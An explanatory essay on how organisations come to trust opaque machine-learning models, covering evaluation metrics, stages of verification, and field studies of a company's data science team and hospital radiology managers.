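# How organisations come to trust machine-learning results they cannot explain

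## Opaque models, explanation and verification: the basic ideas

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. For loan decisions, programmers give a computer the records of many past loans and their outcomes, and a general procedure finds a formula that fits them, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Banks, hospitals, police forces and sales departments act on the results of such formulas. Often nobody in the organisation can explain the formula's result for a particular borrower or patient, and sometimes the people who built it cannot either. When asked to justify using these results anyway, organisations usually point to tests. How good a justification this is depends a great deal on which tests they ran.

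### What a trained model is, and why it may be opaque

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay. It has a table of past loans, with one row per borrower, columns for age, income and account balance, and a last column recording whether the borrower repaid. Data scientists call a general method for turning such a table into predictions an "algorithm", and what it produces from a particular table a "model". One popular algorithm, the random forest, builds hundreds of decision trees from different random samples of the rows and combines their answers. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the balance below $6,000?" Another, the neural network, passes the inputs through layers of simple arithmetic units, and training repeatedly adjusts the numbers in those units until the outputs are close to the recorded outcomes. With either algorithm,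 the trained model takes a new applicant's details and returns a risk score, and the bank refuses the loan if the score is above a threshold it has chosen.

A model is opaque when its users, and often its makers, cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *Trust in Data Science*, a study of a data science team at a large US company, Passi and Jackson (2018) draw three reasons for this from earlier research. The owner may keep the model a trade secret, the people affected may lack the training to read it, or the method may be too hard to grasp even for specialists with full access.

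These kinds of opacity call for different remedies. An inspector with legal powers can overcome secrecy, and a bank that lacks expertise can hire experts, but neither remedy helps much with scale. Even if the bank printed out every question in every tree of its random forest, its best statistician could not usefully explain why one applicant failed. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) distinguish between having access to the steps of a computation and being able to survey them, meaning to check them all in the time a person has. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about the process that matters to justifying its result. The same model can therefore be more opaque to a loan officer than to the engineer who built it. Passi and Jackson note that even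 fairly simple models become hard to follow when the data are large, so choosing a simpler algorithm does not always solve the problem.

### Two kinds of explanation

Someone who asks for an explanation of a model may want to know how that type of algorithm works in general (an explanation of the method) or why the model gave a particular output for a particular case (an explanation of a decision).

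*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows the difference between explaining a model's method and explaining its decision. A 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 a year and $4,000 in the bank applies for a loan, and an automated system turns her down. If the system is a random forest, the bank could explain the method by saying that the model combines the answers of several hundred decision trees, which an algorithm built from the bank's past loans. That explanation would be equally true for every other applicant. In the example, the bank instead explains the decision by telling her that her balance is too low and that she should raise it to $14,000 and apply again.

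A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues proposed using such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have got it on £45,000. They also pointed out that a refusal usually has several counterfactuals, since more than one change might have changed the result. Another widely used technique, SHAP, gives each input a number for its contribution to the output.

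European law distinguishes between disclosing an algorithm and explaining its decision. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In *Automated credit assessment*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) held that merely handing over an algorithm does not explain such a decision, but that telling the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result might do so.

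An explanation of a decision can still mislead. The applicant in the example will assume that saving more than $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money and is 34. Günther and colleagues show that neither follows. A complex model can approve her at exactly $14,000 and refuse her at $15,000, or refuse her because of her new age, and the original explanation would still have been formally correct. She cannot tell from the explanation whether the bank's model behaves this way. They propose that the bank work out and state the range within which its advice holds. In a worked case on German credit data, the applicant learns that any savings above 100 marks will be enough as long as she does not open a checking account, and that changing jobs may make the advice invalid. Explanations therefore need checking too, and an organisation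 that obtains one still needs tests.

### Implicit trust and explicit verification

Implicit trust means accepting a model's outputs without reasons for each one. Explicit verification means testing whether the outputs are right or useful, without looking at how the model produced them. The data science director in Passi and Jackson's study paired the two ideas and offered them to colleagues in place of explanations the director could not give.

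At least until test results are available, trust of this kind has to rest on something else, such as the analyst, the vendor or the algorithm's reputation. Passi and Jackson saw business teams accept results because they came from senior analysts and scientists. They also saw data scientists trust a dataset more when a business analyst had supplied it than when a data engineer had. The Austrian operator relied on a vendor, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, instead of assessing its customer itself. An algorithm's reputation is weaker support than it seems, because a random forest that a bank trained on its own untidy records can perform poorly even if random forests have an excellent record in general.

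A model's record of correct outputs is itself evidence about the model. Durán and Formanek give four grounds for trusting computer simulations: a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, formal checks of the software, agreement between different models, and expert knowledge. Their position is a version of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is usually right. The good reputation of a person, a firm or an algorithm is about as good a reason for trust as the record behind it, which an organisation may or may not have looked at.

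### Counting right and wrong answers

Nearly every test of a model begins by comparing its outputs with the ground truth, the answers that the testers treat as correct. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 past borrowers defaulted, and a model flags 100 of the 1,000 as likely to default. "Positive" here means only that a borrower defaulted or that the model predicted a default.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
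|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 40 (true positives) | 60 (false positives) | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 890 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the event is among all cases, here 5% (50 in 1,000). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 40% (40 in 100). Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags, here 80% (40 in 50). Medical writers call precision "positive predictive value" and recall "sensitivity" (*Deep Learning for Epidemiologists*, 2022). Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right. It is 93% here, but a model that never flagged anybody would score 95%.

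All these figures depend on where the bank sets its threshold. A lower threshold catches more defaulters but also wrongly flags more good borrowers. The AUC (area under the curve, also called AUROC or the c statistic) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The table alone is not enough to calculate the AUC, because the calculation uses the borrowers' risk scores, not just whether they were flagged.

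AUC does not change with the base rate, which makes it convenient but easy to misread. Suppose the same model, with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms among good borrowers, is applied to 10,000 people of whom only 50 will default. It catches 40 of them but also flags about 628 people who would have repaid, so precision falls from 40% to 6% while AUC stays the same. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports a precision-based measure alongside AUC for this reason.

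Statisticians disagree about how serious the problem is. Some would replace AUC with a summary of precision and recall when events are rare. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) accepts that AUC is an incomplete measure but opposes replacing it, partly because precision and recall both leave out the true negatives, which in medicine are the healthy patients the model correctly did not flag.

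A model can rank people well by risk and still get the size of the risk wrong. Calibration is the match between predicted and actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten applicants with a predicted risk of 10% will default.

### Forms of verification, from weakest to strongest

Medicine has worked out the order of tests most fully. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) compares the stages of testing a medical AI system with the phases of a drug trial, and most of the sequence also applies to a bank.

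**Held-out test and cross-validation.** A held-out test measures the model on past cases that its makers kept out of the training data, to check whether it found a pattern or merely fitted the quirks of its examples. Fitting the quirks is called overfitting, and its effect can be large. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) repeatedly built models to predict deaths after injury, using four real predictors and ten columns of pure noise. When they scored models built from small samples on the same data used to build them, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for a large sample. Cross-validation makes the same check but uses the data more efficiently. The analyst cuts the data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. Collins and colleagues generally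 prefer such methods to a single random split, which wastes data and lets an analyst redo the split until the result is flattering.

**External validation** tests a model on data from another place or period, to find out whether its performance carries over. Often much of it does not. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 104 models for heart disease whose median AUC fell from 0.76 on the original data to 0.64 on outside data. About a third of the drop arose because the new patients were more alike, and so harder to rank. The paper also describes a model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUC of 0.78 on held-out images. When researchers compared only patients who were similar in health and in how the hospital had handled them, including the make of scanner, the AUC fell to 0.52. An ordinary held-out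 test does not expose a model's reliance on such factors, because they help to predict fractures in the held-out images as well.

In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases but nobody acts on its outputs. This tests whether it works on the data the organisation actually has when it makes a decision. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a trial at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. Researchers ran a model that predicted length of stay on 1,052 admissions over six months and stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 such evaluations from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all reported AUC, precision or similar figures, but far fewer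 checked the outputs against a ground truth established on site. A bank would have a further difficulty because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

In a **pilot test**, some staff act on the model's outputs on a small scale. It checks whether people can use the model safely and usefully in real work, which past data cannot establish. Its weakness is that it lacks a fair comparison. If loan defaults fall at a bank branch that tries the model, the cause may be an improving local economy.

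A **randomised trial** uses chance to decide which cases or branches get the model, so a difference in results between the two groups is probably due to the model. This tests whether using the model leads to better outcomes than not using it. An accurate model can fail this test, for instance because staff ignore it or would have made the same decisions without it. Such trials are expensive, as *AI as an intervention* (2025) points out, so it makes sense to run the cheaper tests first.

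Monitoring a model in use tests whether it still works. This is the last check in time and gives the strongest evidence about the present, though without a comparison group it cannot replace a randomised trial. Van Calster and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011, it predicted 7.6% when the actual rate was 2.8%. Its AUC showed no steady decline over those ten years, so anyone watching only that number would have missed the problem. A model can also look less accurate because it is useful, since a prediction of death turns out wrong if doctors act on the warning and save the patient.

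### Older answers to the same problem

Long before computers, people had to decide whether to believe results they could not check themselves. Passi and Jackson trace two earlier answers. The historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer described how experimenters in seventeenth-century England won belief partly through the standing of their witnesses, because people trusted gentlemen to tell the truth. The technicians who worked the apparatus went largely unmentioned. The experimenters also reported their methods in a standard form that in principle allowed others to repeat the work, which made distant readers a kind of witness too. Theodore Porter, who studied accountants and engineers, argued that professions turned to numbers and fixed rules when outsiders no longer trusted their judgement, and called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Modern offices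 still rely on both standing and numbers when they defer to a senior analyst or present an accuracy score on a slide. But outsiders can seldom repeat the work, because companies seldom release the data they would need.

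## A field study of one company's data science team

Companies seldom release their data, so researchers who want to watch staff decide whether to trust a model have to get inside a company. Samir Passi did this by working as a data scientist from June to November 2017 at a multi-billion-dollar US e-commerce and media company that Passi and Jackson call DeepNetwork. All names in their study are pseudonyms. DeepNetwork owned more than a hundred smaller companies in fields such as health, law and car sales, and a central team of eight to eleven people built models for them. The company knew it was hiring a researcher. Its lawyers vetted the research documents, and every participant signed a consent form.

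The study draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes. Passi led two projects that the study leaves out and took part in several others. The published account covers two projects on which colleagues did the modelling. Business staff came to see Passi as one of the data scientists and hesitated to criticise the team. Some resorted to phrases like "your team did its best". Their complaints in the published account may therefore be milder than what they said among themselves.

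### The churn models

The first project was about churn, which means customers cancelling a paid service. DeltaTribe, a subsidiary that sold online customer-management services to dentists, vets, car dealers and others, wanted to know which clients were likely to cancel so that its staff could contact them before they did.

Two data scientists, David and Max, had each built a model. David's used two years of monthly records showing which services each customer had switched on. Max's used records of what customers did on the platform, but each day's records overwrote the last, so he had much less history. One model was a random forest, and the other used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects errors left by earlier ones.

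Max's model had an "accuracy" of about 30% and David's about 20%. These figures are precision, by the definition Passi and Jackson give in a footnote. A model with low precision can still classify most customers correctly, as the invented loan model in the previous section did.

The figures disappointed Martin, the director of data science, and one of DeltaTribe's business analysts, who had expected 80% or 90% and said the result shattered those expectations. The scores did not improve over the following weeks, but the data science team became less and less concerned about them. Its project manager argued that business people misread such numbers anyway, taking "90% accuracy" to mean 90% confidence that particular customers would leave. The data scientists added that churn is extremely hard to predict, since a customer may cancel to save money or because the boss said so, and no dataset records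 those reasons. That difficulty may well explain the low scores, but it does not make a list of customers more useful to the person phoning them.

The team also changed how it presented its results. At first, it labelled each customer as likely to churn or not. Later, it gave each customer a probability of churning and ranked them from highest to lowest. Martin was open about the purpose: "By doing this we deemphasize the 30%". If a customer stays, that shows a "likely to churn" label was wrong, but it doesn't contradict a 60% risk of churning.

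A ranked list is a legitimate way to present churn scores. In *Classification, propensity, and churn models*, a textbook chapter for marketing students, Mendoza (2026) teaches analysts to turn the scores into lists that fit a budget. A firm with time to phone 200 customers cares about precision among the top 200, which could be well above 30%. Mendoza also teaches "lift", which measures how much better a list does than one drawn at random. Passi and Jackson report neither lift nor precision at the top of the list for DeltaTribe. From their account, it appears that the team changed the format without checking whether the ranking was any good.

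### Is 30% better than nothing?

The data science team came to think that even poor predictions were worth having. Passi and Jackson write that the team saw a score of 30 as "30 more than zero" rather than 70 short of 100.

The model's results should be compared with a random list of customers, not with zero, because a random list would also include some who were about to cancel. How many depends on the base rate, which the study does not give. When explaining what he wanted from the model, DeltaTribe's chief technology officer used round numbers of 2,700 customers contacted each month and 500 potential churners among them. The table uses his numbers only as an illustration. They do not come from DeltaTribe's records, and the calculation is not in the study.

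| How the company picks 1,000 of the 2,700 customers | Churners on the list | Share of all 500 churners |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 185 | 37% |
| With a model of 20% precision | 200 | 40% |
| With a model of 30% precision | 300 | 60% |
| The list the executive hoped for | 500 | 100% |

With 500 churners among 2,700 customers, the base rate is 18.5%. Max's model would then find 115 more churners than chance, a worthwhile gain, while David's would find only 15 more, hardly worth the effort. These results depend on the base rate. If 5% of customers cancelled, even David's model would do four times as well as chance. If a third cancelled, both models would do worse than chance. The team may therefore have been right that 30% was better than nothing, but they could not establish this from the 30% figure alone.

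Beating chance may be too easy a standard, because DeltaTribe's analysts already had ideas about which customers to watch. The practical question was whether the model's list was better than theirs, and Passi and Jackson mention no such comparison.

The executive and the data scientists also wanted different things from the model. He cared first about recall, and was willing to contact many customers who were in no danger of leaving as long as the list missed few who were. He would trim the list later. The data scientists had instead set up their models for specificity, the share of staying customers whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. They hoped this would keep staff from wasting time on healthy accounts and serve both of his goals. In general, though, setting a model to flag fewer healthy customers also makes it miss more of the unhealthy ones. In the illustration, the list at 30%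 precision would have given neither side much reason to be pleased, because it misses 200 of the 500 churners and 700 of its 1,000 names are customers who would have stayed.

### Why the analysts called the results useful

On 9 June 2017, the data science team presented the results to two DeltaTribe analysts. The presentation included a feature importance list, which ranks the model's inputs ("features") by how much they contribute to its predictions. Whether a customer had enabled email and voice services and how much the customer used the platform both ranked high. Martin asked whether this matched the analysts' gut feeling. "Definitely!" one of them answered. "These are things we already focus on". Within minutes, both had called the results useful. Performance figures came up once in the hour-long meeting, and nobody looked at any individual customer's account. Passi and Jackson conclude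 that the analysts based their judgement solely on the list.

A list of feature importances cannot show that a model is right. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes one common way to produce such a list. The analyst shuffles the values in a single column, so that each customer gets somebody else's value, and measures how far the model's score falls. A large fall shows that the model relies on that column, but a poor model can rely on the same column as a good one. The manual therefore tells users to measure predictive power on held-out data before they calculate importances.

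It also warns about another kind of importance score, which comes with models built from decision trees. If such a model has overfitted, this score can rank a feature highly even though the feature predicts nothing in new data. Both churn models were built from trees, but Passi and Jackson do not say which kind of score the team used.

The match with intuition was useful as a check for gross errors. If the customer's account number had ranked first, everyone would have known that something was wrong. But the match did not show whether the model's precision was 20%, 30% or 80%, which the analysts needed to know before they spent staff time on the list.

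The data science team also had an explanation for results that did not match the company's expectations. One analyst asked why a feature that DeltaTribe considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager replied that the business probably already paid attention to it, so its importance had declined. This can happen if, for example, staff phone every customer whose use of the platform drops and persuade them to stay, so that a drop in use no longer predicts cancellation.

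However, the reply fits badly with what the analysts had just said. They trusted the list because the features at the top were ones they already focused on, and now they heard that focusing on a feature pushes it down the list. If the team accepts both explanations, it can count almost any list as a success. David could have tested the second explanation by using his 24 monthly datasets to check whether a feature's weight fell as DeltaTribe began to act on it, but the study does not record that anyone tried this.

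Agreement with intuition could even count against a model. On another project at DeepNetwork, business staff rejected a model because its results completely matched what they already knew and so gave them "no new information".

At the end of the meeting, the two analysts agreed to run pilot tests to see whether using the results lowered the churn rate. Explicit verification should have begun with these tests, but Passi and Jackson do not report whether they took place or how they turned out.

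The analysts were at least right to plan to measure whether contacting the flagged customers does any good, because better precision would not have told them. Eva Ascarza of Harvard Business School ran two field experiments on this question, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility* (2023). A North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile operator in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit. Choosing the customers most likely to respond to the offer, rather than those most likely to leave, reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. Targeting the customers most likely to leave sometimes increased churn.

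*The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports an earlier experiment with a similar result. A company encouraged some of its customers to switch to pricing plans that would cost them less. Over the next three months, 10% of those customers left, compared with 6% of a control group. The researchers found support for two explanations: the campaign got customers out of the habit of staying put, and it drew their attention to how they had been using the service. A company could therefore lose customers by acting on a churn model even if the model's predictions were excellent. DeltaTribe could have found out whether this was happening only by leaving some of the flagged customers alone and comparing them with those it contacted.

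### The loan model

The second project came from AutoServe, a subsidiary that collected the details of people looking for car loans and sold those details to lenders and dealers. These people, known in the trade as leads, had poor credit scores, usually between 300 and 600, or little credit history. AutoServe wanted to predict which of them a dealer would finance. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) evidently describes the same project under other pseudonyms, since many of the quotations and dates are identical. It includes several steps that the 2018 study leaves out.

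The team first tried to match each lead with the dealer most likely to approve the loan. This failed early because few dealers told AutoServe whom they had approved. The business analysts then turned to credit scores, which they knew mattered a lot to dealers. US law prevented AutoServe from obtaining a person's exact score without consent, so it had only ranges, such as 476 to 525, which partner firms supplied for about 100,000 of roughly a million leads. Market analysis and some word of mouth suggested that leads with scores above 500 were very likely to get a loan, so the task became predicting which leads scored above 500.

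Each step was reasonable given the data. But any test of the resulting model would now measure how well it predicted credit scores. AutoServe wanted to know about loan approvals, and it had little data to check how closely credit scores were linked to approvals.

The next difficulty was that a great many leads fell between 476 and 525, close to the threshold of 500, and nobody could tell which side they belonged on. Max, who had also built the better churn model, tried several ways of separating them, but according to *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, his models did at best slightly better than a coin flip. He then deleted every lead in that range from the dataset, and his neural network reached an accuracy of 76%. Max acknowledged that the solution was imperfect but thought it was a good way forward.

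This "accuracy" is again precision, meaning that 76% of the leads the model placed above 500 did have scores above 500. Passi and Jackson call this better than a 50/50 guess, but that comparison is right only if half of the remaining leads were above 500, and they do not give that share. If it was 70%, a model that placed every lead above 500 would have had a precision of 70%.

The deletion is a more serious problem, because removing the hard cases makes almost any classifier look better. Medical researchers call this error spectrum bias, and Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, advise against dropping patients with ambiguous results for this reason. They cite a reanalysis of heart-scan studies in which some scans were partly unreadable. The AUC was 0.93 when the researchers counted unreadable results as errors, and between 0.96 and 0.99 when they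 handled them in other ways, including leaving them out. Leaving out such patients is still common in medicine. *Diagnostic Performance of the MeMed BV Test*, a 2026 review of a test that tells bacterial infections from viral ones, found that all but three of its studies had left out patients with an unclear diagnosis or a middling test score.

Max reasonably left the borderline leads out of the training data because he did not know the right answer for them. But the model would have had to classify such leads in use. About nine in ten of AutoServe's leads came with no credit range, so staff could not have set the borderline ones aside. Nobody had measured how well the model classified these leads, and mistakes on them mattered most, because the skill in this trade lies in finding people just above the threshold.

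### The director's proposal and the business team's refusal

A project manager on AutoServe's business side recalled getting a slide presentation with some numbers and the name of a technique, followed by an explanation full of formulas. The business team did not like the numbers and could not follow how the model had arrived at them. They wanted the model's decisions explained, but Max had explained the method.

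Max considered such explanations unimportant. He said nobody asks why a child answers "hi" with "hi". The comparison is weaker than it looks because anyone can hear at once that the child has replied correctly, whereas AutoServe often never learned whether a dealer had approved a lead.

Martin explained his position in an interview on 23 August 2017. He could tell a client in layman's terms what kind of algorithm the team had used, what its strengths and weaknesses were, and that the team had checked the model with tenfold cross-validation. He could not say why one customer scored 0.9 and another 0.84. Instead, he said, "I am hoping for implicit trust with explicit verification". The verification would be a pilot test, and if it showed that the model was not effective, he would be "perfectly okay to call it a failure".

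This was a more serious offer than a request to trust the experts, because Martin named a test that the model could fail and accepted the consequences in advance. The test was rather weak, however, because the pilot would only check whether lenders' perception of the leads improved, and a lender's impression is easier to change than its approval rate. AutoServe might have struggled to measure anything more objective, since so few dealers shared their decisions.

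The business team did not trust the model enough to agree to even a pilot, which Passi and Jackson attribute to the missing explanations. Max went back to work on the model. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* adds that the project stopped about two months after discussions in June 2017 because it had not made usable progress.

Martin's arrangement works only if the client will take part in a test of something it does not yet trust, and a client will be reluctant if a bad pilot could upset its own paying customers. The data science team faced the same difficulty as a potential buyer when it considered getting data from Experian, a credit bureau, to improve the model. Max said he could not know whether the data would help until the company had bought them, and the company did not buy them. One way round the problem, which neither account mentions, is a silent trial. AutoServe would have scored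 new leads, sold them exactly as before and later compared the scores with whatever approvals it heard about. This would have required very little trust from the business team.

The churn models, at 20% and 30%, won agreement for a pilot, but the loan model, at 76%, did not. The obvious difference is that the churn analysts received a feature list they recognised, while the loan team received formulas. That fits the view that an explanation makes people willing to test a model even when it is weak evidence about the model. But the projects also differed in their staff, their algorithms and the possible consequences of a failed pilot, and the percentages are not comparable without base rates. The loan team also disliked the numbers, so it might have refused even with a feature list.

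### Algorithmic witnessing, deliberative accountability and trust in the analyst

Passi and Jackson describe two ways staff at DeepNetwork checked models. In "algorithmic witnessing", data scientists retrace the technical work, for instance by reproducing a model or cross-validating its results. Only people with the right training can do this. The term adapts "virtual witnessing", from the history of seventeenth-century experiments. In "deliberative accountability", people with different kinds of expertise question the work together and weigh the numbers against what they know of the business.

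In the loan project, deliberation caught a mistake before it affected the data. Max noticed that more than 50,000 applicants for these loans earned over $5,000 a month. He assumed the figures were errors and wanted to fix them before going further. Martin and DeepNetwork's chief technology officer told him to leave the data alone, because someone with a good salary may also have large debts or a past bankruptcy. Cross-validation would not have revealed the mistake, since the models would still have trained normally on the altered data.

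Both kinds of check can miss problems. A second data scientist who reran Max's code would have got 76% again, but the figure would still not have applied to the leads AutoServe received. To discover this, the reviewer would also have needed to know about the deletion. The company documented its code thoroughly but was much less careful to record the choices its data scientists made when they cleaned data and selected models. Passi tried to make recording these choices a regular practice. In the churn meeting, experienced people deliberated for an hour and approved a list because it looked familiar.

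Sometimes staff relied on a senior analyst's standing instead of checking the work. Passi and Jackson saw this at "a few points" in the fieldwork, so it may not have been usual. Some separate evidence suggests that data scientists build this kind of trust deliberately. Kross and Guo (2021) interviewed ten data scientists in industry and academia about their work with clients and identified six stages, starting with building trust before the project begins. Such trust might have persuaded AutoServe to agree to a pilot, but it can't show whether a model that hasn't been built yet will work.

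### What one company can show

The study cannot show how common any of this is, because it covers one company over half a year. Passi and Jackson also chose the two projects because the tensions in them were easy to see, though they say the patterns were typical of the larger number of projects they observed. They expect practice elsewhere to depend on who makes the final decisions on a project and how much data scientists stand to lose if it fails. Outsiders cannot check their account against the data, because Passi had agreed not to copy the company's datasets or code.

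The study also does not show whether either model deserved to be trusted, because it reports no results from any pilot on the two projects. It does give unusually detailed evidence of how people argued for and against models before the decisive test, whereas a survey asking DeltaTribe whether it tests its models would probably have recorded only a yes.

Flyvbjerg (2006) argues in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* that what a single case can prove depends on which case it is. Some social scientists would dismiss any single case, and he quotes the psychologist Donald Campbell, who once wrote that such studies were "of almost no scientific value" but later became one of their strongest defenders. One of Flyvbjerg's examples is a study of well-paid workers in Luton, an English industrial town. The researchers wanted to test the claim that prosperity dissolves working-class identity,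 so they picked the place where it was most likely to be true. They found a strong working-class culture even there, which made the claim doubtful everywhere else.

DeepNetwork is a somewhat similar case. It had plenty of data and a director with more than thirty years in the industry who volunteered to have his team's models tested in practice. One would expect explicit verification to follow implicit trust there if it reliably did so anywhere. But one business team refused the pilot, and the other agreed to one whose outcome the study does not report. The parallel is imperfect, because Passi and Jackson did not choose DeepNetwork as a favourable case and two projects are a small sample. The evidence is still enough to refute the assumption that a company that promises to verify a model will always do so.

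## Field studies in hospitals, a bank and a police force

A large US teaching hospital got further with testing than DeepNetwork did. In 2019, its managers tested five opaque models on local cases while researchers sat in on their meetings. All five did worse than the managers had expected from the published scores, but the hospital continued with three of them.

### Five tools and their local tests

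For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed 23 managers from January to November 2019 in the radiology department of a hospital they call Urbanside. Most of these managers also worked as radiologists. The researchers observed 31 meetings and held 22 interviews.

The managers began with each tool's published AUC, a measure radiologists have used for decades to judge equipment. They then looked at who had supplied the ground truth, and trusted labels from experienced specialists more than labels from novices. Finally, they compared each tool's outputs with answers from Urbanside's own experts. They called these tests pilots, though they worked more like external validations.

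| Tool | Published score | Developers' ground truth | Hospital's ground truth | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour: outlines three regions of a tumour on MRI scans | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 (overlap with experts' outlines) | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist | Explore further |
| Bone age: estimates a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists | Explore further |
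| Chest triage: moves urgent X-rays up the queue | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists | Explore further |
| Mammogram: marks likely cancers | 0.93 | Biopsies within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's opinion | Left unclear |
| Breast ultrasound: grades a suspicious spot | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's opinion | Left unclear |

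One manager said the tumour tool's outline included half the scalp and missed the important parts of the tumour. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the managers' disappointment but give no scores from the local tests, so readers cannot tell how far each tool's performance fell.

When the managers looked for reasons, they found that the tools had worked with less information than a radiologist has. The ultrasound tool received two cropped images and no patient history. In the research behind the mammogram tool, the developers had withheld patients' earlier images from the radiologists so that people and software could be compared on equal terms. Lebovitz and colleagues note that a radiologist who ignored earlier images in practice would be committing malpractice. The tool's published lead of 0.11 in AUC may therefore overstate its advantage over radiologists working normally.

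### When the ground truth is in doubt

As the managers looked for reasons, they also began to question the answers they had used to score the tools. Each answer was a radiologist's reading, and nobody knew whether the radiologist was right. "There's no gold standard", one manager said. Radiologists often reach different conclusions from the same images and records, and Lebovitz and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic errors affect 10% to 20% of cases.

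An invented example shows how errors of this size distort a test. Suppose experts answer a yes-or-no question correctly in 85% of cases, a model does so in 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right (0.95 × 0.85, or 80.75% of cases) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75%). A tester who treats the experts' answers as the truth will report that the model is 81.5% accurate. Even a perfect model would score only 85%, while a model that copied the experts, mistakes included, would score 100%.

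Using several experts helps if their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 94% of the time. But voting cannot correct mistakes the experts share, for instance because they all learned the same faulty rule.

A biopsy or a few years of follow-up will usually show whether a spot on a mammogram was cancer. Bone age is harder to verify, because radiologists use several atlases and methods that give different results, and no later event shows which was correct. Locating the edge of a brain tumour presents the same difficulty. In such cases, researchers can measure how well the tool agrees with certain experts, but it is unclear whether there is anything else to measure.

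This makes Urbanside's results hard to interpret, especially for the two breast tools. The developers had scored both against biopsies or later diagnoses, whereas the hospital relied mostly on one radiologist's opinion. A disagreement in the local test could mean that either the tool or the radiologist was wrong. One manager said that both had happened often. Another pointed out that it would take at least a year to find out whether an apparent miss was real.

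The hospital's decisions did not follow the published scores or the local results. The managers saw no clear benefit from the breast tools to justify the risk of new errors, and the ultrasound tool took extra time because doctors had to draw boxes around each spot. They kept the triage tool because a radiologist would still read every X-ray, so a false alarm would only change the order of the queue. The department chair had already approved it. They kept the tumour tool because, one manager said, the current method was so bad that "almost anything would be an improvement".

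Accepting a weaker tool makes sense where mistakes do little harm or the alternative is poor. But the managers could have tested whether the tumour tool was better than the current method, and Lebovitz and colleagues describe no such comparison. The managers also hoped that the tumour and bone-age tools would save time, which the local tests did not measure.

### Clinicians who help to choose the ground truth

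One way to get better answers is to involve the people who will use the model. For *If You're Going to Trust the Machine* (2022), Winter and Carusi interviewed seven people in Britain between May and October 2019. The seven were developing three tools to detect pulmonary hypertension, a rare lung disease that shortens lives and that doctors often diagnose late. One tool used hospital records, another heart scans and the third blood samples. All three were at an early stage.

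The radiologist on the scan project considered a label in the old records reliable if a team of specialists had discussed the patient and recorded their conclusion. Otherwise, someone sometimes had to diagnose the patient again from the scans. The computer scientist then cross-validated the model, counting any disagreement with the labels as an error. The score therefore depended partly on the judgement of a radiologist who was helping to build the tool.

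On the records project, a clinician helped decide which diagnostic codes to use, so that the model would compare patients with a relevant group. The data scientist thought the model would be trivial without this help. A model that can only tell very ill people from healthy ones may score well, but it does not solve a problem doctors have.

Winter and Carusi conclude that trust both results from validation and makes it possible. The clinician introduced the records team to about eight specialists from other British centres for the disease, who criticised the tool at length and then agreed to collaborate. This gave the team a way to get outside data. At AutoServe, by contrast, the business team did not trust the data scientists' model enough to test it.

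The arrangement is risky because the same few people choose the ground truth, judge the outputs and recommend the tool to their colleagues. Winter and Carusi acknowledge that the reasoning is somewhat circular but say it is not viciously circular. That is true only if a later test can prove the collaborators wrong. The records tool, whose plans Winter and Carusi describe in most detail, had not yet been tested on new patients. The data scientist expected such a test to be difficult. If the model flags someone who still has no diagnosis a year later, that person may be healthy or may have the disease but not have seen a specialist.

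### Three departments with equally opaque tools

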